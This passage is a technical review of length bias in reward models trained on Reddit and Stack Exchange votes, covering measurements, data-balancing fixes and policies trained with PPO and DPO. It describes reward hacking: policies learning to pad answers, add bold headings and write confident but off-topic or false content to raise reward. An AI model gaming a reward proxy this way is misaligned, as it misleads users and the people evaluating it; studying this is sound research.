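They also gave the original, concise and detailed answers to ten widely used reward models. All ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest, with averages of 4.09 for detailed, 3.23 for original and 1.16 for concise. The detailed answers had both more words and more information, so the test doesn't separate the two. The reward models were general-purpose and had varied training data, so the result applies to reward models in general and doesn't show the effect of Reddit votes. For SHP itself, Hu and colleagues report only that it is one of 14 preference datasets in which the preferred answers are generally longer.

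Their split helps interpret the SHP measurements. Zhang and colleagues equalised the word counts by repeating the shorter answer, which left the difference in information unchanged. A model that could judge the information in each answer should have lost little, but T5-base fell from 0.117 bits to 0.031. This suggests that it was relying largely on the word count, perhaps because it couldn't judge the content well. A stronger model might rely on the word count less, but nobody in the work described here has run the same test on SHP with a range of model sizes.

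#### Academic advice on Reddit

More direct evidence on what voters reward comes from a single subreddit, askacademia, where people ask for advice on academic careers. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, took pairs from it in Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a larger successor to SHP with more than a million pairs, some of them from Stack Exchange. For each factor, such as length, they counted the pairs where the preferred answer had more of it ($C$), the pairs where it had less ($D$) and the ties that their method retains ($T$), and computed

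$$\frac{C - D}{C + D + T}$$

If there are no ties, this equals $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of pairs won by the answer with more of the factor. For length, it's therefore the same as the phi coefficient.

| Factor | Score for Reddit voters |
|---|---|
| Answers the core question | 0.248 |
| Share of facts that give extra helpful information | 0.193 |
| Number of facts | 0.162 |
| Length | 0.151 |
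| Coherence | 0.113 |
| Share of potentially misleading facts | 0.089 |
| Fluency | 0.088 |

The score for length means that the longer answer won about 57.5% of the time. Voters cared more about whether the answer addressed the question than about its length. The number of facts predicted votes slightly better than length did, as one would expect if voters wanted content and longer answers tended to contain more of it, but the gap of 0.011 is too small to be strong evidence of this. Oh and colleagues scored each factor separately, so the table can't show whether length still matters when two answers contain the same number of facts.

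GPT-4o extracted the facts and judged whether they were helpful or misleading. It correctly judged whether an answer addressed the question in 90% of the 50 cases the researchers checked. It was less accurate on misleading facts and often flagged harmless exaggerations, so the unexpected positive score for misleading content probably doesn't mean that academics prefer it.

If the longer answer wins 57.5% of the time, knowing only which answer is longer gives about 0.016 bits of information about the preference label, far below the 0.066 bits for SHP as a whole. Part of the difference is probably that T5-base could also use the size of the length gap. Zhang and colleagues found that length predicts the winner more reliably when the gap is large. Voters in other subreddits may also favour longer answers more than voters in askacademia do.

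Oh and colleagues then asked language models to write five answers to the same post that would merit scores from 1 to 5. GPT-4o almost always made the higher-scoring answer longer, with a length score of 0.964, although the prompt described a helpful response as concise. When GPT-4o instead chose between two real Reddit comments, its length score was only 0.072, lower than the voters'. A model can therefore show little preference for length when judging answers and still make better answers longer when writing them, so a measurement of one shouldn't be used as a measurement of the other.

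### Giving clear wins more weight

Ordinary preference training treats a comment that won by 101 votes to 9 exactly like one that won by 15 to 14. Cho and colleagues replace the yes-or-no label with an estimated probability that the winner is really preferred:

$$p = \frac{v_1 + 1}{v_1 + v_2 + 2}$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two scores. A result of 101 to 9 gives 0.91 and a result of 15 to 14 gives 0.52. The added constants pull small totals towards one half, so 2 to 1 counts for less than 200 to 100.

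The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the gap between the two rewards is $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which is 2.3 for the 101-to-9 pair and 0.06 for the 15-to-14 pair. With an ordinary label, the loss on either pair keeps falling as the gap grows, however large the gap gets.

The formula treats the two scores as votes in a direct contest, but a Reddit user can upvote both comments or see only one. Still, a lead of 101 to 9 is surely better evidence of a preference than a lead of 15 to 14.

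On SHP, clearer labels led to more reliance on length. Comments that won clearly were about 15% longer than those that won narrowly, and a policy trained with the vote-based labels wrote longer answers than one trained with ordinary labels. On UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored, the clear winners were shorter than the narrow ones, and the vote-based method produced shorter answers, about half as long for one version. The method passes on the traits of the clear winners, including their length. SteamSHP's developers also trained on clear wins, so their filter may have strengthened its preference for length in the same way, though the model card gives no measurement.

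Cho and colleagues measured quality by having GPT-4-Turbo compare each trained model's answers with its SFT model's. They also report length-controlled win rates, which adjust for GPT-4-Turbo's preference for longer answers. These are the results for LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, after training on SHP. AlpacaFarm is a separate set of instructions, and IPO is a variant of DPO that trains toward a fixed gap between the rewards for the preferred and rejected answers.

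| Training method | SHP questions | SHP, length-controlled | AlpacaFarm | AlpacaFarm, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.1% | 28.0% | 32.7% | 24.2% |
| DPO with vote-based labels | 51.8% | 41.4% | 55.4% | 49.6% |
| IPO | 48.8% | 42.5% | 51.9% | 48.5% |
| IPO with vote-based labels | 49.6% | 47.6% | 51.7% | 49.7% |

Ordinary DPO on Reddit votes made this model worse, and adjusting for length made the result look worse still. The vote-based labels recovered most of the loss, but after the adjustment none of the four methods beat the SFT model. A smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, did much better. With DPO it won 52.9% of comparisons on SHP questions, and controlling for length lowered this only to 51.8%. The harm from length therefore depended on the model as well as on the votes.

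### Judging with a model trained on the same votes

Stanford NLP recommends SteamSHP both as a reward model and as a tool for evaluating generated text. Using it to evaluate a policy trained on SHP is a problem because both models were trained on the same votes. If that training made the policy write longer answers, it probably also made SteamSHP score longer answers higher, and the extra length will then show up as improvement.

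Suppose that training changes nothing about a policy except that its answers are now longer than the SFT model's for 90% of questions. Suppose also that the judge picks the longer answer 75% of the time. The trained policy then wins

$$0.9 \times 0.75 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 70\%$$

of the comparisons without having become any more helpful.

A model that relies on length will also do well on SHP's test set, because the test labels come from the same subreddits and passed through the same timestamp rule as the training labels. SHP keeps its test posts separate from its training posts, but this only prevents a model from succeeding by memorising particular threads. SteamSHP's 72% accuracy includes every pair that the model got right only because the longer answer had won. The circularity also extends to policies trained on HH-helpful, because SteamSHP was trained partly on that data.

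A win under SteamSHP shows that the policy learned something the voters' labels reward. Testing whether it learned to write better answers requires a judge that wasn't trained on those labels and a control for length, because other judges favor long answers too. Cho and colleagues used both and found that DPO had made LLaMA 7B worse, though SteamSHP might have scored the same answers as an improvement.

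## A reward model trained on Stack Exchange votes and its correlation with length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues measured how closely the scores of a reward model trained on Stack Exchange votes follow length. Zhang and colleagues instead measured how many of Reddit's preference labels a model can predict from length. Singhal and colleagues built their reward models on LLaMA-7B, early in the history of open RLHF. *WorldPM*, which used 150 times as many Stack Exchange pairs, later reported a contrary finding.

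### One base model, three sources of labels

Singhal and colleagues trained three reward models from the same base model. For Stack, they followed Hugging Face's tutorial and used 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, counting the answer with more upvotes as better. For WebGPT, human annotators had compared long answers to general questions. For RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the one it wrote under an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs" was automatically labeled worse.

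To measure the length correlation, they generated eight answers to each of many questions, calculated the correlation between length and reward within each set of eight, and averaged the results. Since each set answers the same question, the correlation can't come from some questions needing longer answers than others.

| | Stack | WebGPT | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Upvotes | Human annotators | The prompt behind each answer |
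| Training pairs | 100,000 | 18,000 | 40,000 |
| Average answer, in tokens | 236 | 169 | 45 |
| Accuracy of the length heuristic | 59.6% | 55.7% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model | 70% | 61.5% | 80% |
| Length correlation over eight generated answers | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The Stack model was right about 10 percentage points more often than the length heuristic. With 10,000 test pairs, the sampling error on its accuracy is only about one point either way, so it had clearly learned something besides length. But the correlation of 0.55 between reward and length is still large. Length statistically accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in reward among answers to the same question.

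Forum votes don't seem to cause more length bias than other labels, since the vote-trained model had the weakest correlation of the three. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) also reports a strong correlation between length and reward for a model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, measured over 4,000 generated answers. But not all labels lead reward models to favour long answers. When Singhal and colleagues trained one on Anthropic's harmlessness data alone, its length correlation was about −0.3, perhaps because a short refusal is usually harmless.

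Across these three datasets, the reward model's preference for length did not consistently rise with how often the longer answer won in the training data. WebGPT had the mildest imbalance in its labels but the strongest correlation between reward and length. Three datasets that differ in so many ways can't rule out a relationship, but they do show that how often the longer answer wins is a poor guide to how strongly the reward model will favour length.

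### How a mild imbalance can produce a strong correlation

The length heuristic is correct when the longer answer has more votes. Reputation, page position and chance also affect votes, and this noise pulls the heuristic's accuracy towards 50%. A reward model always gives the same text the same score, without the noise of individual votes, so even a modest effect of length can stand out clearly in its scores.

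An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the reward is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts, one that depends on length and one that depends on everything else in the text. Among human answers to the same question, the length part has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other part has one of 1.2. If people vote according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the longer answer wins about 59% of the time, close to the real figure for Stack. The correlation between the length part and the total reward is

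$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1.2^2}} \approx 0.38$$

Now let the same reward model score eight answers from one language model. These probably differ less in expertise and correctness than answers from eight strangers. If the standard deviation of the other part falls to 0.75 and the length part varies as much as before, the correlation becomes

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.75^2}} \approx 0.55$$

So a reward model that reproduces the voters' preferences perfectly could still show the correlation that Singhal and colleagues found. They capped generated answers at 256 tokens, so these answers may vary less in length than human ones, which would lower the correlation.

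The example doesn't show that the Stack model imitated perfectly. Finding out whether it relied on length more than necessary requires looking at how it learned, or changing the training data and seeing what happens.

### What the model learned during training

Singhal and colleagues trained the reward models for five passes through the data and tracked their "confidence" on each training pair, meaning the reward of the preferred answer minus the reward of the other. A large positive value means the model is confidently right, and a large negative value means it is confidently wrong. They then averaged each pair's confidence over the course of training.

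For most pairs, the difference between the two answers' scores stayed close to zero, even after the model had seen the pairs repeatedly. Its confident predictions tended to favor the longer answer. The longer answer had won in most of the pairs the model got confidently right and lost in most of those it got confidently wrong.

Singhal and colleagues interpret this as a failure to learn. In their view, the reward model can't learn clear features of quality from most of the pairs, so it learns to use length from a small number of easy ones and then does so everywhere.

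This pattern is good evidence that the model used length, but weaker evidence that it used length too much. If two forum answers are about equally good and the vote could have gone either way, the model's confidence should be near zero. And any model that gives some weight to length will make many of its confident mistakes on pairs where a much shorter answer won, because length is most misleading on those pairs.

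They also plotted the model's average confidence on each pair against how much that confidence varied during training. On WebGPT, the pairs were spread evenly between correct and incorrect predictions. On Stack and RLCD, the model tended to be correct on the pairs where its confidence varied most. They took this as a sign that those two datasets contained other features the model could learn, which fits with the model beating the length heuristic by a wider margin on Stack.

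Singhal and colleagues tried LLaMA-2 13B, which has nearly twice as many parameters and might have found more of those features. Accuracy rose only slightly, and they concluded that size wasn't the main obstacle. But the increase in size was small, and they reported only accuracy for the larger models. A larger model could have reached a similar accuracy while relying less on length.

### Three changes to the training data

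Singhal and colleagues then retrained the reward models on altered data.

**Length balancing** removes the length imbalance in the labels. It groups pairs by the difference in length between the winner and the loser, in steps of 10 tokens, and drops pairs until the winner is longer as often as it is shorter for each size of difference. For example, if the winner was 20 tokens longer in 500 pairs and 20 tokens shorter in 400, balancing would keep 400 of each.

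**Random-pair augmentation** adds pairs that test relevance. It takes the losing answer to a question, labels it as preferred, and pairs it with a winning answer to a different question. The winning answer may be longer and better written, but it's off topic. These pairs increased the amount of data by 25%.

**Confidence-based truncation** used the confidence values from the first round of training. The reported version kept the middle half of the pairs and removed those the model had most confidently got right or wrong.

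| Training data for the Stack model | Accuracy | Length correlation over eight generated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 70% | 0.55 |
| Length balancing | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| Random-pair augmentation | 72.6% | 0.37 |
| Confidence-based truncation | 59.5% | 0.31 |

Augmentation gives the clearest evidence that the original model relied on length more than it needed to. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points while the length correlation fell by a third. That gain is well outside the sampling error for 10,000 test pairs, though a second training run might have given a slightly different result. Results were similar on the other two datasets. On WebGPT, augmentation cut the correlation from 0.72 to 0.35, and accuracy rose from 61.5% to 62.5%. On RLCD, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43 with no change in accuracy. Much of the correlation, then, wasn't helping the models predict the labels.

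Augmentation probably affects how the model treats length as well as relevance. Winners on Stack Exchange tend to be longer than losers, so a winner borrowed from another question will often be longer than the loser it is paired with. In the added pairs, the longer answer is therefore probably the wrong choice slightly more often than the right one. Even if the longer answer is right in half of the added pairs, they reduce the share of training pairs in which the longer answer wins from 59.6% to about 57.7%. This accidental balancing may explain some of the drop in correlation.

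After truncation, the model trained on the middle half was right 59.5% of the time, no better than always choosing the longer answer, and it still had a length correlation of 0.31. Truncation must have removed many confident pairs that were useful for training. Singhal and colleagues also tried the reverse on RLCD, training on everything except the middle, and the overall pattern of confidence stayed the same. They took this to mean that a fairly small number of pairs is enough to teach the model to rely on length.

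Stack was the only dataset on which balancing removed the length correlation and left a model that was clearly better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so an imbalance in the labels can't be the only cause there. On WebGPT, the balanced model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing.

### What the accuracy lost to balancing means

Balancing lowered the Stack model's accuracy by about 8 points. This may be because length really did help predict how people voted, or because balancing removed pairs that the model needed to learn other things.

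Length was a clue on the original pairs, since always choosing the longer answer was right 59.6% of the time. If the longer answer is also usually the preferred one in the test pairs, a model that ignores length is at a disadvantage on them, even if it judges content just as well as before.

A rough calculation suggests how large this disadvantage should be. Treat content and length as two independent clues whose strength follows a normal distribution. The balanced model, which had almost no length correlation, shows what content can do by itself: 61.9% accuracy, which corresponds to a strength of 0.303 standard deviations. The length heuristic's 59.6% corresponds to 0.243. Independent clues combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

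$$\sqrt{0.303^2 + 0.243^2} \approx 0.388$$

A strength of 0.388 corresponds to an accuracy of about 65%. Putting length back should therefore recover about 3 of the 8 lost points. To explain the whole loss, length alone would have to predict the winner about 67% of the time. The calculation is crude, because length and content aren't independent, but it suggests that losing length as a clue explains only part of the drop.

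Lost data could explain the rest. The longer answer won 59.6% of pairs and lost about 40.4%, so balancing must have removed at least 19% of the data, or more if shorter answers won more often at some length differences. It seems unlikely that losing 19,000 of 100,000 pairs at random would lower accuracy by 5 points, but Singhal and colleagues didn't report a model trained on a random sample of the same size as the balanced set. Such a model would help distinguish the two explanations much better than any calculation.

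The pairs that balancing removes are also mostly ones in which the longer answer won, and many of those answers presumably won because they were more thorough. If the more thorough answer were always the longer one, making longer answers win exactly half the time would make more thorough answers win exactly half the time too, and the reward model wouldn't learn to favour thoroughness. In real data the more thorough answer isn't always longer, so balancing only weakens that preference. Some of the accuracy may therefore be missing because balancing weakened a legitimate preference for complete answers along with the preference for length.

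A single accuracy figure can't settle this, because very different models can have the same accuracy. A Stack model would score 70% if it was right on 70% of the pairs won by the longer answer and 70% of those won by the shorter. It could also score 70% by being right on 85% of the first group and 48% of the second.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, published the split that the Stack experiments lack, but for Anthropic's data on AI assistants, where the longer answer wins 58% of the test pairs. These are their results for reward models built on two open language models, before and after a correction for length:

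| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer won | Shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrected | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B, standard | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, corrected | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

The standard Gemma model had an overall accuracy of 66%, but it did worse than chance when the shorter answer had won. The correction lowered accuracy when the longer answer had won and raised it when the shorter one had, with little change overall. We would expect this pattern if the correction removed the length shortcut without damaging the rest of the model.

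Balancing lowered overall accuracy a lot on Stack. If the balanced model gained accuracy on pairs won by the shorter answer, it must have lost more on the others. Without separate accuracy figures for the two kinds of pairs, we can't tell whether the model became fairer between short and long answers or worse at judging both. The augmentation result suggests that a better method could have avoided much of the loss.

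### Later corrections for length

Researchers have since proposed many ways to remove a preference for length without discarding training pairs. One adjusts the reward model's scores after it has given them, another intervenes during training, and a third changes the training data.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) corrects a reward model's scores without changing the model. The method uses a large set of scored answers to fit a smooth curve that predicts reward from length. The prediction for each answer is based mainly on answers of similar length, with closer ones counting for more. The method then subtracts the predicted reward from the actual one. If 300-word answers typically score 2.0 and 100-word answers typically score 1.0, a 300-word answer that scores 2.5 is corrected to 0.5 and a 100-word answer that scores 1.8 is corrected to 0.8, so the shorter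 answer now ranks higher.

The method is fast and needs no new training. Across 33 reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.29 to 0.02 on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model picks the better of two machine-written answers. Combined with a simple length penalty, it raised the average score by 3.11 points.

But the method assumes that longer answers are, on average, no better than shorter ones. If they are better, subtracting the curve removes some of the reward for real quality. Whether the correction appears to improve a reward model also depends partly on whether the test labels favour short or long answers. Huang and colleagues report that always choosing the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on RewardBench. They found the largest average gain there when they subtracted 1.4 times the predicted reward, which makes the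 corrected model favour short answers. On the Stack pairs, where the longer answer wins 59.6% of the time, the same correction would probably lower measured accuracy.

**Bias fitting**, from Zhao and colleagues, corrects for length during training. They first train an ordinary reward model, then train a small second model to predict its rewards from length alone. Training then alternates between the two models. The reward model trains on the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty for any correlation between its rewards and the small model's predictions, and the small model then updates its predictions. The small model can fit a curve as well as a straight line. In the fitted curve, reward rose steadily up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, with a slight decline in some cases, so a fixed penalty per word would overcorrect the longest answers.

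Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zero correlation may be the wrong target, because people often do prefer detailed answers.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, used GPT-4o-mini to change the length of answers while keeping their content, for instance by adding or removing filler, and to make the content worse while keeping the length. If a reward model scored answer A above answer B, but scored B higher once A had the same content in fewer words, the original choice probably depended on length. This reversal happened in more than half of the tests for 47% of the 49,861 pairs they examined. They examined only pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, so the figure doesn't apply to preference data in general.

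They then trained reward models on about 412,000 rewritten pairs. They tested the models on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots, using only pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original model had chosen the longer answer in about three quarters of these pairs. Correcting it raised accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3%, which is about chance. But the corrected model wasn't simply guessing, since a policy trained against it won 37.2% of length-controlled comparisons with a stronger chatbot, compared with 19.0% for one trained against the original reward model.

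None of the three teams tested its method on forum votes. Huang and colleagues used only machine-written answers, and Zhao and colleagues used Anthropic's data. Kim and colleagues started from a collection with seven sources but replaced its original labels with ones from a reward model, so any votes in it had no effect. It is therefore untested whether these methods would have lowered the Stack model's length correlation while keeping its accuracy at 70%.

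Corrections for length bias can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that length affected scores in every reward model it tested, but the direction varied. Some newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, scored short wrong answers above correct ones.

Another risk is that the reward model starts relying on another feature instead. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against a reward with a penalty for each token. The answers became shorter, but they also expressed more confidence, and the model got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish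 a bias that has gone from one that has moved to another feature. Telling them apart requires measuring several features in answers from a policy trained against the corrected reward. In a survey of 30 published corrections, they found none that reported enough evidence to show that a bias had gone.

The same doubt applies to the balanced Stack model. Singhal and colleagues measured its correlation with length but not with other surface features, so it could have started relying more on code blocks or numbered lists while its length correlation fell to −0.09. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) partly checks for this by counting paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length.

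## What happens to answers when a model is trained against the Stack Exchange reward

Singhal and colleagues also trained policies on the Stack pairs, starting from Hugging Face's SFT model for Stack Exchange. They used PPO against the reward model and, separately, DPO, which trains the policy directly on the pairs. Both methods made answers longer, on Stack and on the two comparison datasets. These are the average lengths in tokens:

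| | Stack | WebGPT | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 203 | 100 | 59 |
| After DPO | 248 | 164 | 68 |
| After PPO | 257 | 230 | 94 |

PPO lengthened the Stack answers by 27%, compared with 130% on WebGPT, but Singhal and colleagues stopped every answer at 256 tokens. The Stack answers averaged 257 tokens after PPO (the extra token presumably comes from how they counted), so practically every one reached the limit. Singhal and colleagues report that the policy tended to write without end after PPO, even though their limit was twice the one in Hugging Face's code. The increase of 54 tokens is therefore a minimum, and the experiment doesn't show how long the answers would have become without the limit.

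The limit also makes it hard to compare DPO and PPO on Stack. DPO lengthened answers much less than PPO on the other datasets, and may have done so here too. Some of the growth under DPO could also come from imitating the human answers in the Stack pairs. These average 236 tokens, more than the SFT model wrote, and the preferred ones tend to be longer.

Other kinds of labels also make answers longer. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained with DPO on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained with the larger model's answer always labeled as better.

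### How much of the higher reward came from length

The Stack policy's average reward rose by 0.89 under PPO. To find out how much of this came from longer answers, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards of the SFT model and the trained policy within each bin. They averaged these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers from both models, and called the result the non-length reward gain.

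An invented example with two bins and 100 answers from each model shows how it works:

| Length of answer | SFT answers | Their average reward | Trained policy's answers | Their average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–219 tokens | 80 | 0.0 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 240–259 tokens | 20 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.8 |

The SFT model's overall average reward is 0.12 and the trained policy's is 0.68, a rise of 0.56. The non-length reward gain, which is the rise within each length bin, is only 0.2, or 36% of the total. The other 0.36 comes from the 60 answers in every 100 that moved from the short bin to the long one, where even the SFT model's answers scored 0.6 higher.

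On Stack, the reward gain unrelated to length was 0.48, or 53.4% of the total gain. That share was 27.2% on RLCD and 2% on WebGPT.

The Stack figure for the non-length share is probably too high, though. Singhal and colleagues suggest that technical questions may leave more room for features other than length, but they also point out that the SFT model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had little to gain by writing more. If longer answers had doubled the gain from length, from 0.41 to 0.82, and left the rest unchanged, the non-length share would have been 37%.

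The comparison also suffers from limited overlap, because a length bin is informative only if both models wrote answers of that length. After PPO, nearly all the Stack answers were at the length limit, so the comparison depends heavily on the SFT answers that were just as long. To address this, Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a policy that had stayed closer to the SFT model and found a similar share, 56.5%. This is only mildly reassuring for Stack, because that policy's answers averaged 250 tokens and so were also close to the limit.

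A non-length reward gain doesn't by itself show that answers got better, because a policy would raise it by learning to add bold headings or code blocks without writing any more, just as it would by learning to give correct answers.

### A reward that only measures length

If the learned reward teaches a policy something useful, then it ought to beat a reward that knows nothing about the text. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the reward model with a formula:

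$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was 250 tokens on Stack. An answer of 250 tokens got a reward of 1, and an answer of 200 or 300 tokens got 0.8, whatever it contained.

They also tried an even simpler method, with no training, in which the SFT model wrote eight answers and they kept the longest. A simulated judge compared each method's answers with ordinary ones from the SFT model. The judge came from AlpacaFarm, a set of tools for testing such methods cheaply, and consisted of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets.

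| Method | Stack | WebGPT | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (257) | 58% (230) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 59% (252) | 56% (118) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 58% (248) | 53% (167) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 57% (249) | 48% (141) | 52% (117) |

With 500 questions, the sampling error on each figure is about 2 percentage points, so the four Stack results are indistinguishable. In this judge's evaluations, training the policy against a reward model built from 100,000 pairs of forum answers had no detectable advantage over using a formula that counts tokens or discarding the seven shortest answers.

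One explanation is that the policy could learn little of use from the reward model except to write longer answers. But about half of the policy's reward gain on Stack came from changes other than length, so those changes would have to be worthless, at least by the judge's ratings. The other explanation is that the judge favors long answers so strongly that its ratings credited all four methods for their length and didn't reflect any other differences. Singhal and colleagues warn that the judge may have this bias.

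On the other two datasets, the longest of eight answers did about as well as an ordinary one, even though it was 41 tokens longer on WebGPT and 58 tokens longer on RLCD, so a blanket preference for length doesn't fit these results. The length-only policies wrote shorter answers than these selected ones and did better. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty explains this. Padding and repetition would take the policy far from the SFT model, so the penalty may push it to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers instead. When they removed the penalty, the length-only policies on these two datasets lost most of their advantage.

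On Stack, choosing the longest answer was enough by itself, perhaps because the SFT model sometimes failed badly. One answer printed in the paper contains only three links and a short remark. Picking the longest of eight would usually avoid such an answer, and a sensible judge with no preference for length would still prefer the result. The 57% could therefore come from a bias in the judge, real improvement that correlates with length, or both.

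Singhal and colleagues compared the learned-reward policy and the length-only policy with the SFT model, but not with each other. A direct comparison would have helped, because two policies can beat a third equally often without being equally good. Another way to separate the two explanations is to hold length constant in the judging. Hu and colleagues did this for Tülu 2, a family of general chat models, by comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. In one of their comparisons, the apparent gain from DPO fell by about a third, from 4.73 points to 3.20. Nobody seems to have run this check on the Stack policies.

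### Trying to restrain the policy

The simplest way to keep answers short might be to change the training and keep the reward model as it is. Singhal and colleagues tried four such changes on Stack, and two gave usable results. One was raising the KL penalty from 0.04 to 0.12. The other was reward scaling, which subtracts a running average from each reward and divides by a running standard deviation. Developers mostly use reward scaling to keep training stable.

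| Policy | Average length in tokens | Average reward | Preferred over the standard policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 203 | 0.05 | 42% |
| Standard PPO | 257 | 0.74 | (50%) |
| PPO with reward scaling | 249 | 0.40 | 46% |
| PPO with a stronger KL penalty | 250 | 0.30 | 45% |

(The rise in reward here is 0.69, not the 0.89 used in the binning analysis. Singhal and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is a reason to treat the 53.4% as approximate.)

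The stronger penalty removed nearly two thirds of the gain in reward but only 7 of the 54 extra tokens. Reward scaling removed half of the gain and 8 of the tokens. In both cases, the policy also lost most of its advantage over the SFT model, as measured by the judge. Length may be the easiest thing for a policy to learn from this reward and the last thing it loses when training is constrained.

Again, though, the limit on answer length can hide how much a restrained policy shortens its answers. If the standard policy would have written 400 tokens without the limit, a restrained policy that stops at 250 is much shorter, but the table can't show the full difference. On WebGPT, where answers had more room, the stronger penalty cut the average length from 230 tokens to 120, and reward scaling cut it to 128.

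The other two changes targeted length directly. One penalized answers longer than the SFT average and gave shorter ones a bonus. The other replaced training answers above a length threshold with randomly chosen ones. On Stack, the reward never rose during training with either change. Singhal and colleagues take this as further evidence that length plays a major role in PPO. The problem might also be simpler. The threshold was 224 tokens and the SFT model's answers averaged 203, so a large share of each batch may have been over the threshold from the start, leaving the policy with little to learn from.

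### Training against the balanced reward model

Changing the reward model worked much better. Singhal and colleagues trained a new policy against each of the three retrained Stack reward models.

| Reward model | Average length in tokens | Preferred over the standard policy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 257 | (50%) |
| Length balancing | 148 | 57% |
| Random-pair augmentation | 256 | 58% |
| Confidence-based truncation | 244 | 44% |

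The policy trained against the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, 42% shorter than the standard policy's and 27% shorter than the SFT model's. The judge still preferred its answers 57% of the time. If the judge favors long answers, it chose these despite that bias, which makes the result the paper's best evidence that the standard policy's extra length didn't help readers.

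The balanced reward model was also about 8 points worse at predicting votes, yet it produced the better policy, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the wrong reward model. A reward model can predict held-out votes more accurately by using length as a clue, but PPO then trains the policy to write longer answers.

There is a duller explanation for some of the 57%. The standard policy's answers nearly all hit the limit, so most of them probably end in the middle of a sentence, as at least two of the three printed in the paper do. Answers of 148 tokens have usually finished. A judge might reasonably prefer a complete short answer to the first 256 tokens of a long one, and with a higher limit the balanced policy's lead could shrink. (It could also grow, if the standard policy used the extra room to ramble.)

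The random-pair result does not have this problem. That policy also reached the limit, so its answers were as long as the standard policy's and presumably broke off just as often, yet the judge preferred them 58% of the time. The improvement must therefore come from something other than length, perhaps from staying on the subject of the question, which is what the added pairs were meant to teach. However, the policy reached the limit even though its reward model had a much weaker length correlation (0.37, down from 0.55), so reducing a reward model's reliance on length by a third may not shorten the answers.

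Balancing was less successful on RLCD, where the policy trained after balancing won 44% of comparisons against the standard policy. Singhal and colleagues report no balanced policy for WebGPT. They suggest that Stack has other features that are easy to learn once length is balanced. Those features could be relevance and correctness, or code blocks and lists.

#### Is PPO itself to blame?

Earlier researchers had noticed that answers get longer during RLHF and mostly attributed this to PPO. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives some theoretical support for this by analysing PPO's loss, which is averaged over all the tokens in an answer. Under a common setting, this averaging favours longer answers when the reward is negative, because the penalty per token is smaller, and shorter ones when the reward is positive. The paper illustrates the link between loss and length by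 training a small reasoning model on four olympiad problems.

This mechanism is real, but the main cause of longer answers on Stack was the reward model. The average reward there started slightly positive and ended clearly positive, so the averaging should, if anything, have made answers shorter. (Individual answers can still have negative rewards, and the KL penalty complicates the calculation.) DPO doesn't use this loss, and it lengthened answers too. Most importantly, when Singhal and colleagues kept PPO but swapped the reward model, the average answer fell from 257 tokens to 148. They also found that PPO against a reward model for harmlessness didn't lengthen answers.

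### What the longer answers look like

Singhal and colleagues show three Stack answers from before and after PPO. One question asks whether men and women speak Korean differently and whether a female learner should avoid imitating male habits.

Before PPO, the model's answer has two numbered points. The first is a vague claim that Korean is "gender-specific", and the second turns into advice about choosing female names for characters. After PPO, the answer has three numbered points with bold headings, "Tone", "Pitch/Timbre" and "Use of vowels", and several sentences under each. It looks expert, but it compares Koreans with English speakers and never mentions men or women. It also claims, just before breaking off, that the Korean word for bread has two meanings depending on its tone, although standard Korean isn't a tonal language.

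The bold headings in this answer are new, but all three answers from before PPO already had numbered points, which the SFT model presumably picked up from Stack Exchange. Bold text appears in two of the three later answers. The second of these responds to a question about Symbian, an old phone operating system, with a confident explanation of Android functions.

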